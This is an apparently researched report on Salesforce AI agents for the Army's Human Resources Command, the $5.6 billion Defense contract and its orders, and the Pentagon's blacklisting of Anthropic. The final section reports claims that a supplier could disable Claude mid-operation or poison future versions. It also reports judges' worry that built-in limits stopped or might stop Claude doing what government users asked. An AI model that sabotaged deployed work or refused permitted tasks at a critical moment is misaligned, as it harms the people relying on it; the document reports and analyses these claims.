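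Estimates of how many people HRC serves vary widely. Salesforce's figure of 9.2 million includes relatives. HRC's fact sheet gave 6.4 million, about three quarters of them veterans, and didn't list relatives. Three years later the command included relatives but gave a total of only "more than 4 million", as McClure reported in *Army Human Resources Command moves into future with HRC 2030 initiative* (2023). Salesforce doesn't explain its figure, but it may be counting everyone who could contact HRC, including many who never will.

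In a 2024 Federal News Network interview, *Army adopting HR customer experience framework*, an HRC analyst said that serving soldiers mostly ask about careers and assignments, while veterans mostly ask for records. A veteran may need proof of service for a home loan, or a statement of the points that count toward a reserve pension.

### The older systems and the Digital Front Door

Salesforce says that before the Digital Front Door, HRC's staff had to move between disconnected older systems to answer a case. The company doesn't name these systems or say how many it replaced. HRC's 2020 fact sheet listed 180 personnel applications in its data center.

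Salesforce's own consultants built the new platform. In January 2026 Salesforce announced that it had finished rebuilding the call center four months early and more than $1 million under budget, and was extending the system to the whole command. By August it said the Digital Front Door was in use and helping HRC resolve 600,000 cases a year.

Salesforce also called the platform "the Army's core HR engine", which is an overstatement. The Army has a separate system for personnel and pay, the Integrated Personnel and Pay System-Army (IPPS-A), built on Oracle's PeopleSoft software. AGCRA, an association for the Army's personnel specialists, reports in *How the Army’s New HR Platform helps you support Soldiers* that IPPS-A launched to more than 1.1 million soldiers in January 2023. The Digital Front Door manages requests to HRC, but a soldier's promotion or change of pay still has to go through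 IPPS-A.

IPPS-A has its own case management. Soldiers can look up common questions, open a case and check its progress at any hour, according to the U.S. Army Reserve Command's *Customer Relationship Management (CRM) Guidance for Human Resources (HR) Professionals*. A soldier might report a pay problem there and ask HRC's agent about it a week later. If the agent can't read IPPS-A cases, it won't find his report and may tell him he never made one. Salesforce has not said whether the two systems share cases.

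### The planned tasks and their status

The agents' four main tasks carry different risks. Nobody at HRC checks a routine answer before it goes out. Routing a case to the wrong office delays it, but the staff there will usually notice the mistake.

Policy look-up can serve both staff and the public, but it depends on someone keeping the source documents current. The Army already does this for Staff Sgt. Star, its chatbot for recruiters, which had about 12,000 authorized users in July 2026. According to Dietz, the developers remove outdated documents from the chatbot's sources. HRC would need to do the same for a much wider range of rules.

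Salesforce expects the agents to summarize more than 1,500 cases a day for HRC's own staff. It gives the same figure for all the cases HRC processes, so apparently every case would get a summary. The company expects the summaries to spare front-line analysts from reading long case histories and messages.

In January Salesforce promised soldiers, veterans and families tools to handle "questions and cases without human intervention". In August it promised that HRC's specialists would still make the sensitive decisions. The two promises can both hold if the agents close only simple cases, such as a request for a copy of a document. Neither the company nor the Army has published a list of the cases an agent may close.

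By early December 2026, neither appears to have announced a launch, results or a delay. Four months without news is not long for an Army personnel system. The Army first planned to launch IPPS-A across the force in December 2021, postponed the launch to September 2022 after failed tests, and missed that date too, according to Seck in *Army looking to increase AI role in personnel system*.

### The savings and the 55 million conversations

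Salesforce projects that the Digital Front Door would save $6 million a year through less manual processing, better routing and the retirement of duplicate systems. Military Times credited those savings to the agents, but the projection covers only the Digital Front Door. There is no public estimate of what the agents would save.

A saving of $6 million over 600,000 cases would be $10 a case, which is believable for a system that spares staff some searching and retyping. But Salesforce didn't publish the calculation or the yearly cost of the platform, so the net saving could be much smaller.

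The figure of 55 million agent conversations a month is harder to believe. Salesforce presented it as a projection in its written announcement, but Collins told reporters that "the HRC is managing 55 million conversations per month," according to MeriTalk. DefenseScoop also reported it as the company's estimate of the command's current workload.

At 55 million a month, there would be 660 million conversations a year, or 1,100 for every case HRC resolves. That is about six a month for each of the 9.2 million people in Salesforce's count, many of whom are veterans who may need HRC once in several years. Using HRC's 2023 count of a little over 4 million people, it would be about 13 a month each.

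The Army's own figures are far lower. The call center handled more than 600,000 calls, emails and visits a year, according to Riis's *Army Service Center assists veterans, retirees, families with human resource inquiries* (2021). HRC's 2020 fact sheet adds about 8,300 contacts a day between soldiers and their career managers, or roughly 2.1 million over 250 working days. Together that makes 2.7 million contacts a year, a total HRC would reach in a day and a half at 55 million a month.

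These figures are five or six years old and leave out the website and some smaller offices, but they are very unlikely to miss more than 99% of the traffic. Collins's version therefore looks wrong, unless Salesforce counts something like page views or single messages as conversations. The written projection isn't impossible, since people ask more questions when asking is easy, but it would require about 240 times as many contacts as the Army has reported. If 55 million were a yearly total, each person would have six conversations a year, which is still high but easier to imagine. Salesforce has not defined a conversation or shown how it reached the number.

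### What the agents could improve

The basic case for the agents still holds, because it doesn't depend on their having 55 million conversations. HRC's phone line for veterans was open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Bock's *Army Human Resources Command Veterans Inquiry Branch is veterans' S1* (2023). That is less than a third of the week, and those hours fall overnight in South Korea, where the Army has a large garrison. Someone with a day job in California would have to call before 3 p.m. Pacific time.

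Serving soldiers can already open a case in IPPS-A at night, but they have to wait for a person to answer it. In 2024 the call center offered veterans and relatives little beyond phone and email, and HRC was planning automated self-service for them, according to Federal News Network. With self-service, a widow could find out on a Sunday evening which form to send, instead of waiting to call on Monday.

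Many of the questions are probably simple enough for AI agents to answer. HRC told Riis that its call center settled 75% of inquiries at the first contact, which suggests that most callers need a fact, a form or a status update. If AI agents handled even half of those inquiries, the phone queue would be shorter for people who still prefer to call. That would help veterans and older relatives, for whom MeriTalk described the call center as essential, even if they never use an AI agent.

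If each summary saved ten minutes of staff time, summarizing 600,000 cases a year would free 100,000 hours, roughly the work of 55 full-time employees. The ten minutes is only an assumption, and time spent checking the summaries would reduce the total. But when a case passes through three offices, three people have to read the same history, and a good summary would help each of them.

The Army has some results from a similar project. In 2026 its communications and electronics command added an AI chatbot to the help desk for the Army's budget and supply software. On the first system to get it, the average time to resolve a request fell from one business day in January to 0.71 days in March, according to Deegan's *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (2026). This is encouraging, but it compares only two months at one help desk, and Deegan gives no figures on how often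 the answers were right. Users had about 6,800 exchanges with the AI across three systems in the first half of the year, so 55 million a month would be far beyond the Army's experience so far.

Human staff also make mistakes and can rely on outdated rules as easily as an agent can. An agent with a well-kept library may give more consistent answers than a large call center with new employees. The agent should be compared with HRC's current service, including the questions that go unanswered because the office is closed.

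### What an error could cost a soldier

Some wrong answers, such as a link to the wrong form, only waste time, but others can cause a person to miss something that is hard to get back. For example, a soldier can transfer unused Post-9/11 GI Bill education benefits to a spouse or child only while still serving. If she believed an agent that told her she could do it after leaving the Army, her children could lose several years of college funding.

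A pay error can also grow before anyone notices. If a wrong date in a soldier's file makes his pay too high, the Army can reclaim the excess months later, when he may already have spent it. If he was not at fault, he can apply to have the government waive the debt.

Timing matters especially for promotion because a selection board sees a soldier's file as it stands when the board meets. An officer whose file contained a serious error can ask for a special selection board to reconsider it, but under Army rules that request can fail if the officer could have found and fixed the error beforehand with reasonable care. An agent that wrongly told an officer "your file is complete" could therefore do harm both by leaving the gap in the file and by giving the officer a reason not to check.

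The law gives little protection to people who follow bad official advice. Charles Richmond, a former civilian welder for the Navy, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. A specialist there gave him an outdated rule, so he took extra work and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the bad advice could not entitle him to money Congress had not authorized. A current policy library might have prevented the specialist's mistake, but a soldier who relied on an AI agent's wrong answer would probably be in the same legal position as Richmond.

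Wrong summaries are a less obvious danger because a person still makes the decision. HRC processes claims under a military insurance program for traumatic injuries. The program paid more than $19 million on 856 claims in fiscal year 2020. It can pay $25,000 if an injury leaves a soldier unable, for 30 days in a row, to do at least two basic activities, such as bathing and dressing, without help.

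A claim might include forty pages of medical notes. A note from day 25 describes the soldier as "managing well at home", but in a later letter his wife and a nurse explain that he needed help to wash and dress until day 41. The agent's summary includes the note but omits the letter. A specialist with a full queue concludes from the summary that the soldier recovered after 25 days and rejects the claim. The specialist had full authority over the decision and applied the rule correctly, but relied on an incomplete summary.

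Staff would have caught this by reading the file, but the summaries are meant to spare them that reading. A sensible compromise would let staff rely on summaries for routing and status questions but require them to open the documents before refusing a benefit. Linking each statement in a summary to its source would make that quicker, but wouldn't lead staff to a letter the summary left out. Maj. Gen. Thomas Drew, who led HRC in 2023, told McClure that a decision the command can't justify openly is probably not a good one. A specialist who has read only the summary would struggle to justify a decision openly.

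If 1% of summaries left out something important, the omissions would affect 6,000 cases a year. A 1% error rate across 55 million monthly conversations would mean 550,000 wrong answers a month.

### Soldiers' rights over their records

Soldiers and veterans have two main ways to correct an Army record. One is the Privacy Act of 1974, which gives US citizens and permanent residents the right to see most of the records a federal agency keeps on them and to ask for corrections. The agency has ten working days to acknowledge a correction request. If it refuses, it must give its reason, and the person can ask for a review, add a statement of disagreement to the file and go to court.

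This works best for plain facts, such as a wrong birth date. For disputes over an evaluation, a discharge or a promotion date, a soldier who has tried the other remedies can apply to the Army Board for Correction of Military Records, a panel of civilians. The board can change a record to correct an error or "remove an injustice", which may help someone who lost a benefit through bad advice. Soldiers normally must apply within three years of discovering the problem, though the board can excuse a late application. By law it must decide 90% of applications within ten months, so correcting an agent's mistake this way could take most of a year.

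A soldier who gets bad advice also has to prove what was said, and after a phone call often has only their memory of it. An agent can leave a complete transcript, which could help soldiers if HRC keeps it and lets them download it. Summaries and transcripts that HRC files under a soldier's name would generally count as records under the Privacy Act, so the soldier could ask to see them. But if the system generates a summary on screen and then discards it, the soldier would have nothing to request, even if the summary had influenced a decision.

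The Privacy Act also requires agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about people accurate and complete enough to be fair, and to protect those records against misuse. The same duties apply to contractors that run such record systems for an agency. But a person can win damages only if the agency's violation was intentional or willful, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that distress without financial loss doesn't qualify.

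Personal data is already at risk without AI agents. In September 2026, an agency warned in a notification letter that unauthorized users had accessed files with personal information on US military personnel, as Oliverio reported in *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (2026). Agents would give HRC more data to protect, because soldiers may type details about their health, debts or marriages that they would never put on a form.

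### Measures of success

Salesforce's projections cover money, conversations and cases summarized. The last two would rise with use even if the answers were poor. The Army's help desk project has somewhat better targets: at least 20% fewer requests for staff, 20% less time to resolve them and a 20% higher resolution rate. But requests could also fall because people give up, so HRC would need to find out whether people got the help they needed.

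| Measure | How HRC could check it |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Specialists compare a random sample of conversations with the soldiers' files and current policy |
| Serious errors | Count separately the answers that could cost someone pay, a promotion, a benefit or a deadline |
| Complete summaries | Staff read the full file for a sample of cases and record what the summary left out |
| Problems settled | Track who contacts HRC again about the same matter within 30 days, by any route |
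| Correct routing | Count the cases that an office has to send on to another |
| Waiting time | Measure from first question to final result, by day and by night |
| Access to a person | Record how many people ask for a specialist and how long they wait |
| Net saving | Subtract licenses, checking and the cost of repairing errors |

HRC should break these results down by group, since a good average could hide poor service for survivors or older veterans. It should also ask the people it serves about their experience. According to MeriTalk, Maj. Gen. Rampy, the command's head, said HRC can finish an action quickly without ever asking the soldier "How did you feel about that experience?" HRC has already sought this kind of feedback for its new website, launched in January 2026, through surveys, focus groups and user tests, as Sherwood described in *HRC Unveils Modernized Website to Improve Soldier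 Experience* (2026).

Satisfaction can't replace the accuracy checks, because a soldier may be satisfied with a wrong answer until the deadline has passed. HRC would also need to measure a baseline before the agents start, including its human staff's error rate. Its 2024 plan for self-service tools was to start with the call center and add the other directorates later. If it introduces the agents in the same order, it could compare offices that have them with offices that don't yet, which would be much stronger evidence than comparing one month with another.

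## The $5.6 billion contract and the orders under it

HRC buys its Salesforce software through a contract that every part of the Defense Department can use. The contract has a ceiling of $5.6 billion, a figure Salesforce repeats in most of its military announcements. The orders on public record through April 2026 commit about $117 million, or 2% of the ceiling.

### From an Army license to a department-wide contract

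In the summer of 2025 the Army set out to combine its separate Salesforce purchases in one enterprise license agreement, with a single set of prices for the whole service. It signed with Computable Insights, Salesforce's subsidiary for national security work. The agreement could run for five years and had a ceiling of $99.7 million. HigherGov, which republishes federal contract data, lists it under its federal contract number. *W519TC25C0037* (2025) includes a correction from the department that gives July 31 as the award date. The Army later dated the award to June 27, the day the five years began.

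The 2025 agreement covered licenses and support. In its award notice, reprinted in HigherGov's *Salesforce Software Licenses* (2025), the Army excluded services for putting the software into use. By late August, the Army had committed $16.6 million.

Other parts of the department soon began asking the Army about the agreement, according to Washington Technology's *Veteran-owned business protests Army’s $5.5B sole-source Salesforce contract* (2026). The Army and Computable Insights finalized a replacement on January 22, 2026, and announced it four days later. The whole department can use the new contract, which also covers professional services, so an office can license the software and also pay Salesforce to build a system.

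The contract's ceiling is $5,644,302,996, almost 57 times the old one, according to the official award notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. Offices can place orders until June 26, 2035. Salesforce calls this a ten-year contract, though only nine years and five months remained when the Army awarded it. The ten years apparently count from the start of the 2025 agreement. They consist of a five-year base period and a five-year option that the Army can decline.

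### What the ceiling means

This is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. It sets terms and a ceiling on the total value of all orders, but an office has to place an order before Salesforce earns any significant money. Salesforce said in a footnote to its January announcement that the ceiling is "not a guaranteed purchase amount". The department funds each order separately.

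A contract's ceiling can be far higher than what the government buys under it. On the day it announced the Salesforce contract, the department also announced an Air Force contract for maintenance labor, shared by 17 companies. That contract has a ceiling of $7.01 billion, but the Air Force committed only $11,500 when it signed.

An individual order can also have several values. The Army has committed $0.8 million to one small order for Salesforce products. The order would be worth $4.4 million if the Army took up every option through September 2031, according to HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-W519TC26FA212* (2026). The committed money is listed as "obligated" in contract records, which means the government is legally bound to pay it. The obligated amount is the best public measure of what the department has bought so far, though some of the money may not have reached Salesforce yet.

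The department would have to order about $600 million a year to reach the ceiling by June 2035. The Army wrote that the ceiling reflects "anticipated growth and scalability needs" across the department. It redacted the amount from the document containing that explanation but published it in the award notice.

### Why the Army held no competition

Federal agencies must normally let companies compete for a contract, and must justify in writing any award made to one company without competition, known as a sole-source award. HigherGov's *Salesforce Software Licenses and Services* shows that the Army relied on a rule for cases in which there is only one responsible source and nothing else will meet the agency's needs. The award notice could mislead readers because its standard wording, that bids "were solicited via the internet with one received", sounds like a competition that only Salesforce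 entered.

Washington Technology summarized the Army's reasons. The department wanted Salesforce's low-code platform, a tool for building applications with little programming, together with the services. Salesforce is the only source of the platform, and resellers of its products don't offer that combination. The department also already depends on Salesforce in many places. Moving to another platform would take years, with two systems running side by side, and the Army expected the cost and disruption to harm recruiting and readiness.

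The argument about the platform is partly circular, because if the Army defines what it needs as Salesforce's software, only Salesforce can supply it. The argument about switching is stronger, at least for the Army's recruiting system, which already runs on Salesforce. But the contract is also open to offices that have no Salesforce software, and the argument doesn't apply to them because they have nothing to migrate.

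In its *Justification and Approval for Other than Full and Open Competition*, the U.S. Army asked for one approval to cover maintenance, subscription renewals, advice and professional services for the whole Defense Department. An Air Force office that renews its licenses therefore doesn't need to write its own justification. Offices still need one for new licenses and services "not covered under the original ceiling and not previously competed".

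The Army doesn't define "original ceiling" there, so it is unclear how many purchases this affects. On one reasonable reading, a command buying a product for the first time, such as AI agents, must explain why it didn't consider other suppliers. That would make these purchases somewhat slower. Salesforce says the contract cuts buying times "from months to days", which seems much more likely for a renewal than for a first purchase.

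TurboVets, a small veteran-owned business in Frisco, Texas, protested the award to the GAO on February 4, arguing that it could provide comparable software and services and that the Army should have let it compete. It withdrew the protest later that month without giving a reason, according to Washington Technology's *Small business drops challenge to $5.5B Salesforce sole-source contract* (2026). The GAO had been due to decide by May 15, but because of the withdrawal it never ruled on whether the Army's reasons for not holding a competition were good enough.

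### Pooled buying and dependence on one supplier

The Army justifies buying this way mostly on price and flexibility. According to *PEO Enterprise awards Army-wide ELA for CRM software* (Christ, 2025), commands under the 2025 agreement pay rates that reflect the whole Army's buying power, and a central team tracks the licenses. Bill Hepworth, who heads the Army office in charge of the agreement, said program managers previously had to predict next year's use and commit the money in advance. He said they could now buy what they needed when they needed it and drop products they had stopped using.

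The orders offer some evidence of the flexibility Hepworth described. In March 2026 the Army placed a one-month order and a three-month order, though these could also have been stopgaps while officials prepared longer ones. Most of the money is in one-year, fixed-price orders, and a buyer who takes a year of licenses still has to guess how many it will use.

Christ gives no figure for the savings. The Army did publish one for an earlier sole-source agreement with ServiceNow, another maker of workflow software. An official compared the agreement's value of $432 million over five years with an estimated $3.9 billion without it, according to the U.S. Army's *ACC-RI IT team establishes Army Enterprise Agreement for ServiceNow*. The official called $3.9 billion "unaffordable" and said the Army could never have bought the software at that price. The $3.4 billion difference is therefore not money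 the Army would otherwise have spent, though the Army may well have negotiated a very good discount.

Resellers have the most immediate reason to object. Dozens of companies resell or install Salesforce products, and Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) expected the Army's decision to leave them with far fewer chances to bid. Within weeks of the decision, Carahsoft, a large reseller, had apparently lost Air Force business. On February 12 the Air Force gave notice that it would combine 83 Salesforce contracts into one order through Carahsoft, according to SAM Daily's *DAF Enterprise Salesforce Consolidation* (2026). By the end of the month it had instead placed an order with the same title directly with Computable Insights, under the Army's contract.

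Competition between resellers can lower the price of Salesforce licenses, but it doesn't give the buyer a choice of platform. Competition between platforms matters more in the long run, and the Army has alternatives to Salesforce for new systems. According to FedOps, the Army's call for proposals to modernize its logistics, finance and personnel systems listed Appian, Palantir, PowerApps, SAP and ServiceNow among the approved development platforms, alongside Salesforce.

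An order from the Army Corps of Engineers shows how dependence on a supplier can grow. The Corps wanted a "digital assistant" for the project managers in its regulatory program. It awarded the second phase to Computable Insights without competition because the software was proprietary and the company had done the first phase, according to Govly's *Award for USACE Regulatory Project Manager Digital Assistant Phase 2* (2026). This may have been sensible, since a new supplier would have had to start over, but the same reasoning would apply even more strongly to a third phase.

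The Army has also said publicly that leaving Salesforce would take years, which could weaken its bargaining position. Negotiated rates protect the department for products already on the price list, but they would help less with products Salesforce adds later, or when the contract ends in 2035. An outside commentator quoted by ClearanceJobs warned that the department could enter the 2030s with technology suited to 2026. That isn't inevitable, because no office has to order from the contract, but an office that has built its daily work on the platform will find it hard to stop using it.

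### Money ordered so far

HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009* (2026), the record of the whole contract, gives two different figures for the money obligated. The summary gives $105.9 million, but a later part of the page gives $81.5 million and lists $105.9 million as the current value of the orders and $106.4 million as their potential value. The $81.5 million figure is correct, because it matches the records of the individual orders.

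The Air Force had obligated $74.1 million, according to HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-FA701426F0060* (2026). The Army had obligated another $6.5 million for Project ARIA, an initiative sponsored by its chief of staff, according to HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-W15P7T26FA002* (2026). These total $80.6 million, and about $0.9 million in other orders would account for the rest.

This calculation also shows that the total is out of date, because it doesn't include five orders placed in March and April. HigherGov last modified the contract record on February 27, 2026. One of the five is the small order with options described above. The largest paid for the Army's recruiting system, the Accessions Information Environment, which was the biggest user under the 2025 agreement. That order was worth up to $22.7 million for three months, according to HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-W519TC26FA223* (2026). The one-month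 order, in HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-W15P7T26FA003* (2026), was for $4.6 million of licenses, support and services.

HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-W9124D26FA142* (2026) records a $9.1 million order from HRC to move its customer service to Salesforce over one year. That is more than the $6 million a year Salesforce expects HRC's platform to save, though part of the $9.1 million is presumably a one-time cost. The Corps' digital assistant cost $5.4 million according to HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-W912HQ26FA079* (2026), or $5.2 million according to Govly's listing.

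| Order | Start in 2026 | Length | Obligated | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force licenses and services | February 28 | 1 year | $74.1 million | $98.5 million |
| Army recruiting system | March 27 | 3 months | $16.0 million | $22.7 million |
| HRC customer service | March 27 | 1 year | $9.1 million | $9.1 million |
| Project ARIA | February 23 | 1 year | $6.5 million | $7.0 million |
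| Corps of Engineers digital assistant | April 27 | 11 months | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Army licenses and services | March 26 | 1 month | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |
| Army order with options | March 27 | 1 year, or 5½ with options | $0.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Other orders included in the February total | Before the end of February | Not listed | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| **Total** | | | **$117.4 million** | **$152.6 million** |

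The obligated total is 2.1% of the ceiling, and the potential value is 2.7%. The department won't reach the full potential value of these orders, because the recruiting order ended in June with $6.7 million still uncommitted. But the Army presumably still needs recruiting software, so it has probably placed another order since then. The total by December 2026 is likely to be higher than the table shows.

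The Air Force accounts for almost two thirds of the money. If it renewed its order at the full $98.5 million every year until 2035, it would spend a little over $900 million, about a sixth of the $5.6 billion ceiling. The department would need several more customers of that size to approach the ceiling.

None of the order descriptions mentions AI agents. The Corps' digital assistant sounds closest, but its listed functions are routing projects, handling map data, following conditional steps and filling in templates, all of which ordinary software can do. Part of the reason may be that Agentforce 360 received its IL5 authorization only in August. HRC could pay for its agents under the March order or a later one. The contract records don't yet show how much the department is spending on agents.

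### The Air Force's $72 million license

In May 2026 Salesforce announced a $72 million enterprise license agreement with the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, and described it as a task order under the Army's contract. The only Air Force order in the table is worth up to $98.5 million and started almost three months earlier.

These are most likely the same purchase. Both cover the whole Department of the Air Force and merge many separate contracts into one, and the $74.1 million obligated is close to the announced price of $72 million. The February notice may explain the $26.5 million gap. The Air Force planned a fixed-price order with some "not to exceed" lines, which cap spending on items whose final cost isn't known yet. If the order followed that plan, the $72 million would be the price of the licenses, and most of the gap would be room for extra licenses or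 services that the Air Force may never buy. The additional $2 million already obligated could be the first of those extras.

Salesforce didn't give an order number, so the Air Force may have signed a second order in May. But it would be strange to buy a year of department-wide licenses in February and buy them again in May. If the Air Force did, the total in the table is $72 million too low.

This announcement does quote a government official, Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, who said that enterprise-wide contracts speed up procurement and make better use of resources. He did not mention AI agents, but Salesforce described the agreement as a foundation for them and said the Air Force was testing Agentforce through "pilot access".

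Washington Technology's *Air Force taps Salesforce’s Army contract for personnel modernization work* says near the top that the agreement "will bring agentic artificial intelligence to workforce and logistics management", but explains only at the end that the Air Force will be able to pilot Agentforce. A pilot is a much smaller commitment, and neither Salesforce nor the Air Force has published any results from it.

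### The 441st squadron's vehicle system

The most detailed account of how the Air Force uses the platform is about managing vehicles. The 441st Vehicle Support Chain Operations Squadron has 85 people and manages more than 84,000 vehicles, worth $13.5 billion, at nearly 389 locations. According to Salesforce, the squadron's old fleet management system was being retired and had sometimes gone down for days at a time.

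The new system combines inventory data from the bases and from older record systems. Staff at a base can use it to request a vehicle, arrange for it to be moved, record its arrival and update its condition. It has supported more than 51,000 requests. Another application finds vehicles for unplanned needs, such as support for a presidential visit. The squadron used to spend days working out which vehicles were eligible, and Salesforce says this now takes minutes. That would be a large improvement for such a small staff, but the company hasn't published how it measured the time.

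All of this is ordinary software for keeping records, searching them and moving requests along, though Salesforce now puts the Agentforce brand on much of its range. The squadron, for example, uses Agentforce Public Sector to collect its vehicle data in one place. The software includes some predictive analytics to help estimate when vehicles will need replacing, but these forecasts don't look up records or start procedures by themselves.

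Salesforce wrote in July that the squadron was "already exploring AI use cases". It might use AI to enter data into other systems, check vehicle identification numbers and predict maintenance needs from sensor readings. Data entry would be the clearest job for an agent, which would have to read a document, find the right vehicle and update its record. As of July 2026, the squadron used Salesforce applications but not AI agents. The tool for coordinating repairs and the automatic budget calculations were not yet available either.

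### Rune Technologies and supply planning

Most of the work ordered so far is office work, such as recruiting, customer service and fleet records. On October 29, 2026, Salesforce announced that it had agreed to buy Rune Technologies, whose software helps military planners forecast what supplies units will need and decide how to use what they have. Salesforce did not disclose the price, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Deal Would Add Rune’s Logistics Software for Military Units* (2026).

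Rune's software is designed to work when a unit has a poor network connection or none at all. It combines records from the military's central systems with recent updates from units in the field. Salesforce's existing products run in the cloud, so a battalion can't use them if it loses its connection. With Rune's software, it could still estimate how many days of fuel it had left, using its own counts and the last data it received.

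A mistake in this work could have faster and more serious consequences than one in a personnel office. There is usually time to correct a wrong date in a soldier's record, but a unit that receives too little fuel may have to stop moving. The estimates also have to be useful when the central data is hours or days old. Army and Marine Corps units already use Rune's software, according to Salesforce. The company says the software makes forecasts and helps with decisions, but doesn't say that it places orders by itself.

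Salesforce expects to complete its purchase of Rune in the last quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in January 2027. It could then try to sell Rune's software through the Army's contract. The Army's justification would probably require a separate explanation for such an order, because an office's first order for a supply planner isn't a renewal.

Salesforce also said its defense business was growing 80% a year and had customers in all six military branches. It gave no revenue figure for that business and instead cited the contract's $5.6 billion ceiling as a milestone.

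## The exclusion of Anthropic's models

Salesforce says its military customers can choose which AI model runs their agents, except for models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Its executives "suggested" to reporters that, to get the IL5 authorization, the company had to attest to the Pentagon that it had disabled Anthropic's models and features. According to DefenseScoop, they said the platform was otherwise "model-agnostic" and that a policy setting could re-enable Anthropic's products if the Pentagon changed its position.

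DefenseScoop doesn't quote the executives on the attestation, and neither Salesforce nor the department appears to have published it. It is therefore unclear exactly what Salesforce promised, or whether DISA or another office asked for the attestation. The account fits the orders the department had given its contractors by then. Ordinary cloud security probably wasn't the reason for the demand, because the government had cleared Claude for IL4 and IL5 data in June 2025.

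### The dispute over two uses

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

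Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy commercial data on millions of people but lack the staff to read it all, while an AI model could. Amodei said the limits came from knowing how the models fail, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to.

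The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious drawback during an operation.

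The two sides therefore largely agreed on what the military should do with Claude in 2026. They disagreed about who should set the limits and whether "lawful" was a strict enough limit. The department has a good point that elected officials, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters. But Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't address Anthropic's concern about surveillance that the law might allow.

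On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. The government later conceded in court that he had no legal authority for that ban.

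### Two laws and two rulings

The department made the designation under two laws, in separate letters dated March 3. Anthropic had to file its challenges in different courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear cases under one of the laws, enacted in 2018.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
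|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise trying to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise trying to "manipulate" a product |
| Products covered | Technology for national security systems | Information technology in general, including cloud services |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
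| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hacking or planting malicious code. She held that a company does not become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term. She also found the evidence thin. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By the summer the government no longer defended that claim, and it did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department is running it.

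The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that the department tests each new version before using it. She also noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had not shown that he had considered less drastic measures, as section 3252 requires.

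The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. They considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.

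On this reading, limits that Anthropic builds into Claude can count as manipulation even if the company fully discloses them. The majority noted that such limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

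Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the same list of verbs and the law's history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

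The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit also gave the department more deference on national security. The judges also had partly different concerns. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would sabotage the military and found none. Katsas worried that Claude might refuse a task at a bad moment, which could happen without sabotage.

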